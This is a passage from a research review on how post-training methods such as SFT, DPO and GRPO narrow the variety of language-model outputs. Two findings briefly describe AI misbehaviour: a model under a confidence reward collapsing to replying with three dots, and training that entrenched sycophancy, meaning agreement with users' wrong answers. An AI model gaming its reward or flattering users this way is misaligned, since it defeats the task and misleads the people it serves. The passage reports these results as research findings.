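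Masking is better at preventing total collapse than narrowing. Ye and colleagues also trained the models directly on test problems, without the answers. Before training, the Llama model solved 49% of problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, at least once in eight attempts. This fell to 31% with majority voting and 41% with masking, even though the average attempt became more accurate in both cases. The model stopped finding some correct answers that it used to find occasionally. This is expected, because the reward still goes to reasoning that leads to a popular answer.

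### When all correct answers earn the same reward

An answer key removes the bias in the reward, since a rare correct solution earns as much as a common one, but training can still narrow the range of methods a model uses. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, used 469 problems that can be solved in at least three ways. They asked an AI judge to group correct solutions by approach, so that an algebraic and a geometric solution would count as different but two wordings of the same algebra would not. The judge agreed with human labels on 85% of a sample of pairs.

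In sixteen correct solutions by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the judge found an average of 2.30 approaches before GRPO and 1.79 after. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the average fell from 1.96 to 1.76. Both models nevertheless became better at mathematics. The smaller model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15% to 28%, and the share of problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose from 60% to 64%.

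In the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, equally good answers keep their prior ratio, but that result describes the end point of perfect training. GRPO can depart from it because it learns step by step from the solutions it happens to sample. Suppose that one correct method appears in 40% of a model's solutions and another in 2%. The common method gets twenty times as much credit in total, although each use of either method gets the same amount. Only 15% of groups of eight samples contain the rare method, and it gets no credit in the rest. The ratio of the common method to the rare one therefore grows. The KL penalty draws the ratio back towards the prior, but only weakly when β is small. Ye and colleagues, for example, set it to 0.005.

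*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) proposes an "unlikeliness" reward to counter this, which gives a correct solution more credit if it has a low probability under the model. Lee and colleagues list it among several methods that try to preserve variety by adjusting the reward. The method makes the sharpening exponent α negative, but only among correct solutions. This restriction keeps the reward from encouraging nonsense, much as the quality threshold does in the mode-anchored rewards of GX-Chen and colleagues. The method is easy to apply where a program can check the answer. For jokes or advice, the developer would need another way to tell an original answer from a bad one, and a reward model that favors familiar text would be a poor choice.

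### Learning from good answers or from bad ones

In GRPO, developers can give above-average and below-average answers different weights, which affects how varied the model's outputs are. Because the model generates all the answers, reinforcing a good one concentrates probability on something it already produces, whereas suppressing a bad one frees probability for all the alternatives.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, tested this on open-ended medical questions in Chinese, which can have many acceptable answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on above-average answers only, on below-average answers only, or on both. The reward combined format checks, similarity to a reference answer and an AI judge's score. When the model trained only on above-average answers, the entropy of its predictions fell rapidly and its replies became shorter, whereas training only on below-average answers kept entropy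 higher and made replies longer.

The model trained on bad answers gave lower-quality replies. On questions from five medical departments, an AI judge scored it 0.54 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for the model trained on good answers. On a set of urology questions, the scores were closer, at 0.70 and 0.74. The model trained on bad answers matched the wording and meaning of the reference answers more closely, which Zeng and colleagues interpret as a sign of diversity. That is a strange measure of diversity, since a model could match one reference answer by repeating it. The fall in entropy is better evidence, but the researchers did not measure how much several replies to the same question differed.

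On the urology questions, giving bad answers five times the weight of good ones worked best, but this ratio had no clear advantage on the other set of questions. With another model, Qwen2.5-7B, training on bad answers alone gave the lowest scores for single replies. Zeng and colleagues therefore varied the weight on good answers during training, in proportion to the ratio of the model's current entropy to its starting entropy. As the model's predictions become more concentrated, good answers count for less. On the urology questions, this method scored slightly worse than the best fixed weight (an average of 0.664 against 0.672), but its results depended much less on the initial setting.

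These findings are consistent with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that weighting votes by the loser's probability worked better than weighting them by the winner's. In both cases, a model benefited from learning which of its likely answers are bad, and such training removes little variety worth keeping.

### From mathematics to taste and values

Results from mathematics only partly carry over to tasks like writing jokes. When many attempts at a math problem reach the same number, their agreement is evidence that the number is right, so sharpening can help a lot before it does harm. When many samples produce the same joke, their agreement mostly shows that the joke is common, and each alternative that disappears may have been as good as the one that remains.

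The feedback loop can also occur on tasks that have no right answer. Ye and colleagues tried a confidence reward on WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing tasks, and the model soon replied to nearly every request with three dots, an output it was almost certain of. Outcome masking prevented this collapse and reached a score of 4.04, compared with 3.52 for the unmasked version just before it collapsed. These scores are another model's ratings of quality and don't measure variety.

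A collapse this complete is much less likely under WPO or a filter, because raters' votes still determine which answer in each pair training should favour. The experiments with self-generated rewards are therefore good evidence for the direction of the pressure, but not for its size.

The closest experiment on behaviour that involves values concerns sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first trained models on conversations in which the assistant confirmed users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, which made the models inclined to confirm wrong answers too. One of the methods they then tested samples three replies to each prompt and trains the model on the one with the highest per-token likelihood. This method raised the rate of sycophancy by 4.2 percentage points on average and lowered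 it in only 15% of runs.

In the control experiments, choosing between candidate replies seemed to raise sycophancy more than likelihood as such did. Sycophancy did not increase (the change was −0.7 points) when Africa and Mani trained on a single reply built from the most likely token at each step, which is also highly probable text. It did increase when an outside reward model chose among the replies. They also found that their methods as a group raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base Llama models but had almost no average effect on the instruction-tuned versions. They measured the strengthening of one habit but not diversity, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models lost alternatives.

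There is also evidence that a model's prior can represent more than the majority view. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM, the labelling method of Wen and colleagues, to find the most coherent set of labels for the opinions of people in each country, rather than one set for everybody. With these labels in the prompt as examples, the model predicted further survey answers correctly 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples had human labels. Labels that were equally accurate but less coherent did not work as well.

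The model's expectations can therefore substitute for human feedback even on questions of value, if someone specifies whose values are wanted. Ordinary preference data rarely includes this information. Compared with the model's unaided guesses, predictions improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and got worse for Brazil.

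## Where variety is lost across the stages of training

A few developers publish a saved copy of their model, or checkpoint, after each stage of training. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts to see at which stage the answers become more alike. Preference training can't explain the loss of variety that an earlier stage already removed, however the votes are weighted. In most of these comparisons, SFT removes more variety than the preference stage after it, but the balance differs between models and tasks.

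### SFT compared with RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the first careful comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and used each version to generate 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a post varied much less in wording and meaning. A third measure, which uses a classifier to check whether sentences from different summaries contradict each other, did not differ meaningfully. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike.

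The researchers then used the same reward model without RLHF, to pick the best of 16 summaries written by the SFT model. Across different posts, the chosen summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries. The reward model's scoring therefore doesn't fully explain why RLHF made summaries of different posts more alike, so the way RLHF optimises the model must also matter.

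A stronger KL penalty, which should have preserved more of the SFT model's variety, lowered both the quality of the summaries and the variety among summaries of the same post. The exact solution of the objective therefore does not reliably predict the result of a real training run.

Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful loss of variety in models trained to follow general instructions, though they suspect their measures work poorly on long answers. They also found that RLHF models performed better than SFT models on unfamiliar inputs. Their diversity tests did not include the base model, so they show how much variety was lost during RLHF but not during the SFT before it. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) followed every step of a controlled pipeline and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the spread of next-token predictions differently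 from the variety of finished outputs.

### Three routes from one base model

The most detailed audit is by Karouzos and colleagues, who compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters. Twelve of them descend from the thirteenth, the base model, by three routes:

- **Think** models reason before they answer. Their SFT data consists of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
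- **Instruct** models answer directly. They go through the same kinds of stages, but their SFT data comes from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- **RL-Zero** models skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. There are six of them, trained with different rewards.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from code and mathematics to stories and contested questions. They removed the Think models' reasoning and measured only the final answers. Their four measures were distinct n-grams, embedding distance, the Vendi score and the contradiction measure used by Kirk and colleagues. The table shows how much each stage changed the embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's value.

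| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |
| Average of all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 |

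The finished Think model kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and the finished Instruct model kept 34%. DPO accounts for about 6% of the diversity lost in the Think line and 35% in the Instruct line, partly because SFT had left less for DPO to remove in the Think line. But DPO also removed a smaller share of what remained after SFT in the Think line, about a tenth compared with more than a third in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model has narrowed, its preferred and rejected answers are so similar that they give DPO little training signal. The preference data also differed between the two lines, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

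The effect of each stage varied by task, which the average doesn't show. On stories and contested questions, where sameness is most worrying, SFT caused most of the loss of variety in both lines, and DPO removed between 3 and 11 points. The largest DPO losses in the Instruct line were on summaries, competition mathematics, code reading and factual questions.

SFT does not always narrow a model. The Instruct line started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. A second round of SFT on broader data then restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity, and the −38 figure is the net result of both rounds. The content of the training examples seems to matter at least as much as the method.

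#### Reinforcement learning without SFT

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, even though their training had no KL penalty. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to destroy variety, but these models improved much less than the finished Think and Instruct models. The RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on one attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred the finished models' stories 97% of the time. The RL-Zero rewards had nothing to do with stories, so there was little reason for the stories to change.

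Variety fell more when models were tested on prompts they had trained on. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) describes a 200-step run of reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training prompts at successive checkpoints, and the answers grew less varied as training went on. In the Olmo audit, most of the tasks were far from what the RL-Zero models had trained on.

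### How much of the lost variety was error

A model becomes less varied when it stops giving wrong answers, and that loss of variety is not a problem. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and measured embedding distance both among all 16 answers to a prompt and among only the correct ones. If only the first distance falls, training has removed mistakes, but if both fall by the same amount, the correct answers have become more alike.

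The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model on a test of following precise instructions (IFEval), GSM8K and two programming tests (MBPP and HumanEval). The last column is the drop in variety among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share of the fall that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
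| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's summary gives the shares as 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The tasks rank in the same order, but the two calculations disagree about MBPP. A separate measure of structural differences between correct programs supports the view that the MBPP outputs really narrowed. The average difference between two correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for the Instruct model, while on HumanEval it stayed at 0.59.

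The HumanEval results are the strongest evidence that some of the lost variety came from incorrect outputs. The base model's programs differed a great deal, but mostly because many failed in different ways. Its few working programs were already similar, and training made working programs only slightly more similar. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it includes only the problems for which each model wrote at least two correct programs. For the base model, these were probably the easier problems, which may allow less variety.

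These results support the argument that improbable answers are often noise, but only for some tasks. On IFEval, nearly all of the lost variety was among answers that met the requirements. For example, an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs about a city has many correct answers, and losing most of them does not improve accuracy.

Training can also remove correct answers. TruthfulQA's questions invite a common misconception, so the most familiar answer is often wrong. The base model answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts on 28.5% of these questions, compared with 19.3% for the finished Think model and 19.6% for the finished Instruct model. In the Think line, this share fell from 21.5% to 13.8% at the DPO stage, and reinforcement learning later restored most of that loss. Taking the most common of the 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, because the models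 had converged on the misconception.

Stories, jokes and advice cannot be split this way because they have no answer key. The judge strongly preferred the finished models' stories, which suggests that much of what disappeared was bad writing. But as the audits of raters showed, an AI judge may prefer familiar text, and a preference for one story over another does not measure how many good stories were lost.

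### Different words, similar meanings

Averaged over the 15 tasks, embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in the finished Instruct model. The Vendi score, which estimates how many answers in a set are effectively distinct, fell from about 3.4 for 16 base-model answers to about 1.8 for 16 answers from a finished model. Wording often became more varied even as embedding distance fell, as in the short stories mentioned earlier. On the contested questions in PRISM, the length-adjusted count of distinct n-grams rose from 0.24 to 0.74 for Think and 0.70 for Instruct, while embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09 for both. This pattern holds mainly for open-ended tasks, and on GSM8K wording became more uniform too.

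On the contradiction measure, a score above 1 means that answers contradict each other more than they agree. Stories scored 1.16 for the base model, 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct, so the finished models still wrote stories that differed in what happens. Embeddings mostly capture theme and style, which can converge even when the events differ. On contested questions, Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether contradictions reflected different points of view or incoherence.

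They also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to test whether the reasoning caused their sameness. They conclude that this did not restore diversity and that the loss is therefore in the model's weights. However, the embedding distance of news summaries rose from 0.09 to 0.22, close to the base model's 0.28, while the summaries' win rate against human-written references dropped from 98% to 50%. The conclusion holds better for the other tasks, where diversity hardly changed.

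#### The branching factor

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) defines another measure of concentration, the branching factor, as the exponential of the average entropy per token. This is the effective number of options for the next token. Post-training reduced the branching factor of Llama models two- to fivefold overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

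This measure helps explain how a model that has narrowed so much can still vary its wording. Even at a branching factor of 1.2, the effective number of different 100-token texts is 1.2 to the power of 100, or about 80 million, but nearly all of them could make the same point. The first few words often settle the approach, so a small number of openings can limit what the rest of an answer is about.

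To find out where the concentration comes from, Yang and colleagues had the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers, with a much smaller instruction-tuned model supplying the next word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of these interventions came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor dropped. A few words in an assistant's style were enough to make the base model's output more predictable. On this account, post-training mostly selects narrow ways of answering that the model had already learned in pretraining.

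### Whether other audits agree

Yang and colleagues also measured the branching factor by stage, using a story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO reduced it more than SFT did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%. In a separate open pipeline, SFT lowered the factor from 4.05 to 2.35, about 90% of the total fall, and either DPO or standard RLHF then lowered it to 2.17.

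A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new preferences on the model's latest answers kept part of the variety that ordinary DPO lost. The researchers suggest that fresh answers expose the model to possibilities missing from a fixed dataset. The result comes from only one pipeline, but it fits the earlier finding that the choice of answers to compare can matter as much as the preferences between them.

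*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures diversity by how hard each new answer is for a language model to predict from the previous ones. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 lost diversity at every stage, from SFT through DPO to reinforcement learning. All three comparisons were specified in advance and statistically significant. The preference stage therefore reduces diversity further, even where SFT has a larger effect.

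None of these measures detects a shift towards convention. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) comes closer by asking models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", and scoring how rare each answer is among those of all the other models. Across 105 models, 95% of the answers to "Name a tree" were "oak". In three open pipelines, SFT moved models towards the common answers more than any other stage, and the later stages changed little. The scores compare models only with other models, whose usual answers may differ from people's. One-word answers also cannot show how one story or argument differs from another.

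Researchers disagree somewhat about where narrowing occurs. Parikh cites work by Liu that uses a different measure of sameness within a model and traces the narrowing to preference optimisation. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since a model can come to favour the common answer during SFT and then favour it more strongly during preference training.

### How a random choice settles on one answer

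Random choices are useful for studying the loss of variety in detail because every option is equally good. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, another open model, to make 15 kinds of random choice, such as picking a digit, rolling a die or naming a prime below 50. They began the model's reply with one of 100 openings, from a drum roll to "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

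In the base models, the choice of number depended heavily on the opening. One opening produced mostly sevens, while another favoured ones. After SFT, the model had nearly the same preferences whatever the opening, and they closely resembled the base model's preferences after one particular opening. DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated probability on the answers that were already most common. By the end, these answers had 1.43 times their base-model probability in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tülu 3.

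Samanta and colleagues compare the process to crystallization, in which a liquid solidifies around a seed. Their claim that SFT selects an existing pattern is weaker than it looks, because they identified the seed afterwards as the closest match among 100 candidates. A search that large will usually find something similar. The agreement between openings after SFT is harder to dismiss. The pattern of concentration also did not hold for random numbers between 1 and 500, and the researchers limit their claims to choices from a small set of options.

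During DPO and reinforcement learning, common answers became more likely relative to equally good rare ones, as they would with a sharpening exponent above 1. A typicality bias could have caused this, but so could training on other prompts, by making the model more decisive in general. The experiment does not distinguish between the two.

### When training favours one side

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, in which a model usually gives one view but may still give another on request, from a loss of steerability, in which it can no longer give another view even when asked. The loss of steerability is more serious, and an audit of default answers can miss it. Default collapse resembles the preference collapse of Xiao and colleagues, in which a minority view practically disappears.

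They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six such differences, they trained one copy of a model towards each side and tested it throughout training. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to Llama 3.1. The tests included questions about work and family, two topics they kept out of the training data.

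With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. As training continued, they became worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to. The same happened with DPO and RLHF, and the effect was stronger with a weaker KL penalty. The models lost this ability later when they wrote in their own words, and some could still argue for the opposing option after they had stopped picking it.

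The models increasingly got it wrong when asked only to identify which of two answers expressed the opposing view, so they were mostly not refusing to express it. The researchers trained the worst-affected Llama models on this identification task alone. After a few updates, both identification and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the default answers stayed largely on the trained side. The lost ability seems to have been easy to restore, though part of the recovery may be practice at a closely related task, since the identification and steering prompts had similar wording.

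This experiment is deliberately extreme, and Dierking and colleagues say it is not meant to describe deployed models, whose training combines many goals. In the main preference runs, every label favoured the same side, whereas ordinary preference data contains dissent. A filter that drops surprising votes removes some of that dissent, which makes the data more like the data in this experiment. How much more depends on how many votes the filter drops and whether those votes share a point of view.

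### Method, data and teachers

Stages differ in their data as well as their method. In Olmo 3, the Think models learned to imitate two teachers during SFT, while the Instruct models learned from several. Karouzos and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two lines to this, but the Instruct line also had a different starting point and different preference data. A clean test would start from a single checkpoint and vary only the method or only the examples. Base models also complicate comparisons because they often misunderstand requests, so some of their variety comes from answering the wrong question.

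A stage audit may also attribute to SFT a loss of variety caused by preference training in another model. The teachers for Olmo 3 had already been through their own post-training. If preference training had made their answers conventional, Olmo 3 would have learned those answers by imitation, and the audit would count the loss under SFT. Preference training across the whole chain of models could therefore account for more of the loss than the small DPO figures for stories suggest.

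None of these pipelines is known to isolate the effect of likelihood weighting. The DPO results give a sense of scale by showing how much variety a preference stage removed in particular models, but they don't show how much more the weights would remove. In the Instruct line, for example, DPO reduced the diversity of stories by 9 points, and the finished model kept 37%. If weighting votes by likelihood doubled that loss and changed nothing else, the model would keep 28%. If weighting had no effect, as the invariance theorem implies under ideal conditions, the model would still keep 37%.

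## Variety and creativity in released models and in the work of their users

Most people use models whose developers publish no checkpoints, so researchers can test only the finished models. They ask many models the same open-ended questions and compare the answers with each other. The better studies also compare them with answers from people. The results show what users receive, but not which stage of training produced it.

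### Repetition within and between models

Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings. One model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 79% of the time. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

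Two answers to the same request can have a similarity of 0.8 even when they express different ideas, because they share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues compare this figure with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11, though they now describe that baseline only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues used the original answers but compared only those to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared subject, format and vocabulary don't explain all of the similarity.

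For each request, Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar answers from a pool of 25 models and found that they came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that this number would be 1 if the models did not overlap at all and about 22 if they were indistinguishable.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on twelve topics. Each model's answers had an average similarity of 0.805. By this measure, the newer models were no more varied than older ones.

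### How people answer the same questions

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so many in a group of human writers might also choose that metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* by using OpenAssistant, a public dataset in which volunteers had answered chatbot requests themselves. They put 390 of those requests in 13 languages to 23 open models. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two different people.

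Comparing one model with many people is slightly unfair, since one person asked the same question fifty times would also repeat themselves. The comparison is still relevant to users, who hear from many people but often consult the same model. Comparing different models with different people avoids the problem, and the models' answers were more alike than the people's in 12 of the 13 languages, while in Basque the people's answers were more alike. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', which could affect the result. Cutting all answers to 500 characters barely changed the gap between a single model and the volunteers, but Davey and colleagues do not report the same check for different models.

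They also found that the gap was larger in languages that a model could translate well. Some of the weakest models looked varied in Japanese and Basque only because they wrote incoherent strings of characters. This supports the view that some of the variety missing from better models was noise.

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) counted distinct answers more directly. They trained a classifier on human judgements of whether someone who had seen one of two answers would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs. They then sampled ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts from each of 20 models. GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct answers on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. In one example, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid as the best car of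 2023 five times out of five, while eight of the researchers named eight different cars. The eight researchers' answers to 100 of the prompts were more varied than those of the leading models, even though all eight worked or studied at the same institution and so probably agreed more than a random group would.

Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma 2 gave 5.7 distinct answers with 2 billion parameters and 3.0 with 27 billion. But some of the small models' variety was of little use. The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers of all (6.7) but scored below GPT-4o on a measure that also counts quality. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored highest on that measure, so its extra answers were not simply bad ones.

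#### One-word answers

Parikh compared the one-word answers of 105 models with lists that American students had written around 2004, counting only the first item on each list. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 categories. On average, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Models nearly always name oak when asked for a tree, while 31% of the students put it first. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of students but made up 3 of 828 model answers.

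Repetition within each model doesn't explain this, because when Parikh gave each model a single vote, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. The two groups had the same most common answer in only 5 of the 14 categories in this comparison, so the models weren't simply copying the most popular human answer. They seem to have conventions of their own, although 92% of their votes went to answers that at least one student had written.

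Countries were one of the two exceptions. Two thirds of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers. People from the same place also give similar answers, and a more diverse group than American undergraduates would probably have given more varied answers in most categories. The procedures also differed, since the students wrote whole lists while the models gave one word.

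Parikh also cites research by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests were far more similar to each other than people's were.

### The newest models

Parikh's data, mostly from September and early October 2026, covers models including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

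Parikh measures rarity in bits, and each extra bit means that a model's answers are, on average, half as likely to appear among those of the other models. OpenAI's models fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Google's from 2.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anthropic's fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest score of any model, but some later models scored higher, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. These comparisons mix small and large models. Parikh found no clear overall trend when comparing only models of similar rank.

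Reasoning before answering made models more conventional. In 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 bits with default settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning.

Some of the newest models repeat unconventional answers instead. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight attempts, while most models gave other answers. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

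### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model, which has had no post-training, with four post-trained versions of it. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, as people tend to. The base model also gave 7 most often, but its answers were spread much more evenly. When the models wrote ten random numbers in a row, the post-trained versions mostly avoided repeating any, although a truly random sequence of that length usually contains repeats.

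Predictability is a disadvantage in games such as rock, paper, scissors. West and Potts had the models play against a program that had access to their probabilities and chose the best reply to the most likely move. In their version of hide and seek, the model picked a hiding place and the program searched the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter versions.

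| Version | Rock, paper, scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21 | 6 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Finished Tülu 3 | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's instruct model | −50 | −38 |

The preference stage did considerable damage here, in addition to the damage from SFT. The post-trained versions also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base model did not consistently show.

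West and Potts also had the base model and two post-trained versions write four-line poems on coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. People compared the poems in pairs, in separate tasks for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. On every topic, a base-model poem ranked first for originality and a post-trained model's poem ranked first for pleasantness. Overall preference correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08.

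This experiment was small, with four topics and five poems per model on each, but it suggests a problem for preference training that does not depend on how developers weight the votes. The raters could recognise originality but did not favour it when choosing the poem they preferred, so a reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would give original poems no advantage.

### Good answers that resemble one another

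Answers can become more similar without changing the average quality score, because each answer is scored separately. Suppose that users rate all four coffee jokes 8 out of 10. If training raises the most common joke from 40% of answers to 91%, as it did for model A, the average rating is still 8 and no single user would notice the change, but the chance that two users get the same joke rises from 30% to 83%.

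Karouzos and colleagues tested the finished Olmo 3 models and found that their stories had improved, according to a judge, but had also become more alike. Ordinary benchmarks do not detect this loss of variety. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues examined 67 benchmark papers from two conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found that over 90% evaluated models on only one answer per prompt.

Training adds to the problem if reward models give different scores to equally good answers. To test for this, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human votes on each of 500 pairs. They compared these with scores from six reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models, using an answer's perplexity to derive the language models' scores. All three kinds of score agreed less well with people when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed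 with each other.

Some of this drop is unavoidable, because any scorer has more trouble ranking things that differ only slightly. The experiment doesn't show whether the scores favoured the more familiar answers. But even arbitrary differences in score can concentrate a model on one answer when the KL penalty is weak. The perplexity result suggests that likelihood weighting relies on a poor guide to quality when several answers are good.

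Banayeeanzade and colleagues found a similar weakness in the choice of the next token. They gave Qwen3.5-35B the beginning of a story, tried continuing it with each of many possible tokens, and had another model judge whether the completed text made sense. Many acceptable tokens had lower probabilities than unacceptable ones, so no probability threshold could keep all the good continuations and exclude the bad ones. A likelihood filter would have the same problem if this is also true of whole answers.

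### People who write with a model

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports the experiment most closely related to preference training. People wrote argumentative essays with suggestions from GPT-3, with suggestions from InstructGPT, or without a model. InstructGPT is GPT-3 with SFT and RLHF added, so the comparison helps separate the effect of post-training from the effect of getting help from any model.

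Writing with InstructGPT made essays significantly more alike and less varied in wording and content, while writing with GPT-3 had no significant effect. The difference came mainly from InstructGPT's text, and the sentences people wrote themselves remained as varied as before. The experiment cannot show whether SFT or RLHF reduced the variety of InstructGPT's suggestions.

According to Parikh's summary, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that writers who had help from GPT-4 produced better stories, but their stories were more like one another's. Karouzos and colleagues cite a similar result for brainstorming, in which people who used ChatGPT produced less distinct ideas. Both studies used finished chatbots, so they are evidence about the effect on users but provide less evidence than the essay experiment about its cause in training.

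### Other reasons why models agree

None of these tests compares released models whose developers weighted votes by likelihood with those whose developers did not. Models could also produce similar outputs because they were trained on much the same web pages or on text from the same few chatbots, or because their developers follow similar safety rules.

#### Shared pretraining

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that most of the agreement is already present in base models. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors dealt with the five test topics or used the comparisons they were looking for. For time, nostalgia, doubt and language, the trained model still used one comparison clearly more often than any other, but it did not do so for hope.

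They then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the added metaphor was already the model's most common one for that topic, it appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. When it compared the topic to food, the model did not use it. After training on an example that called time a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of answers. The model began using such a comparison only after training on five to seven copies of the example. Ordinary SFT can thus amplify common answers much more easily than rare ones, even when there are no votes to weight.

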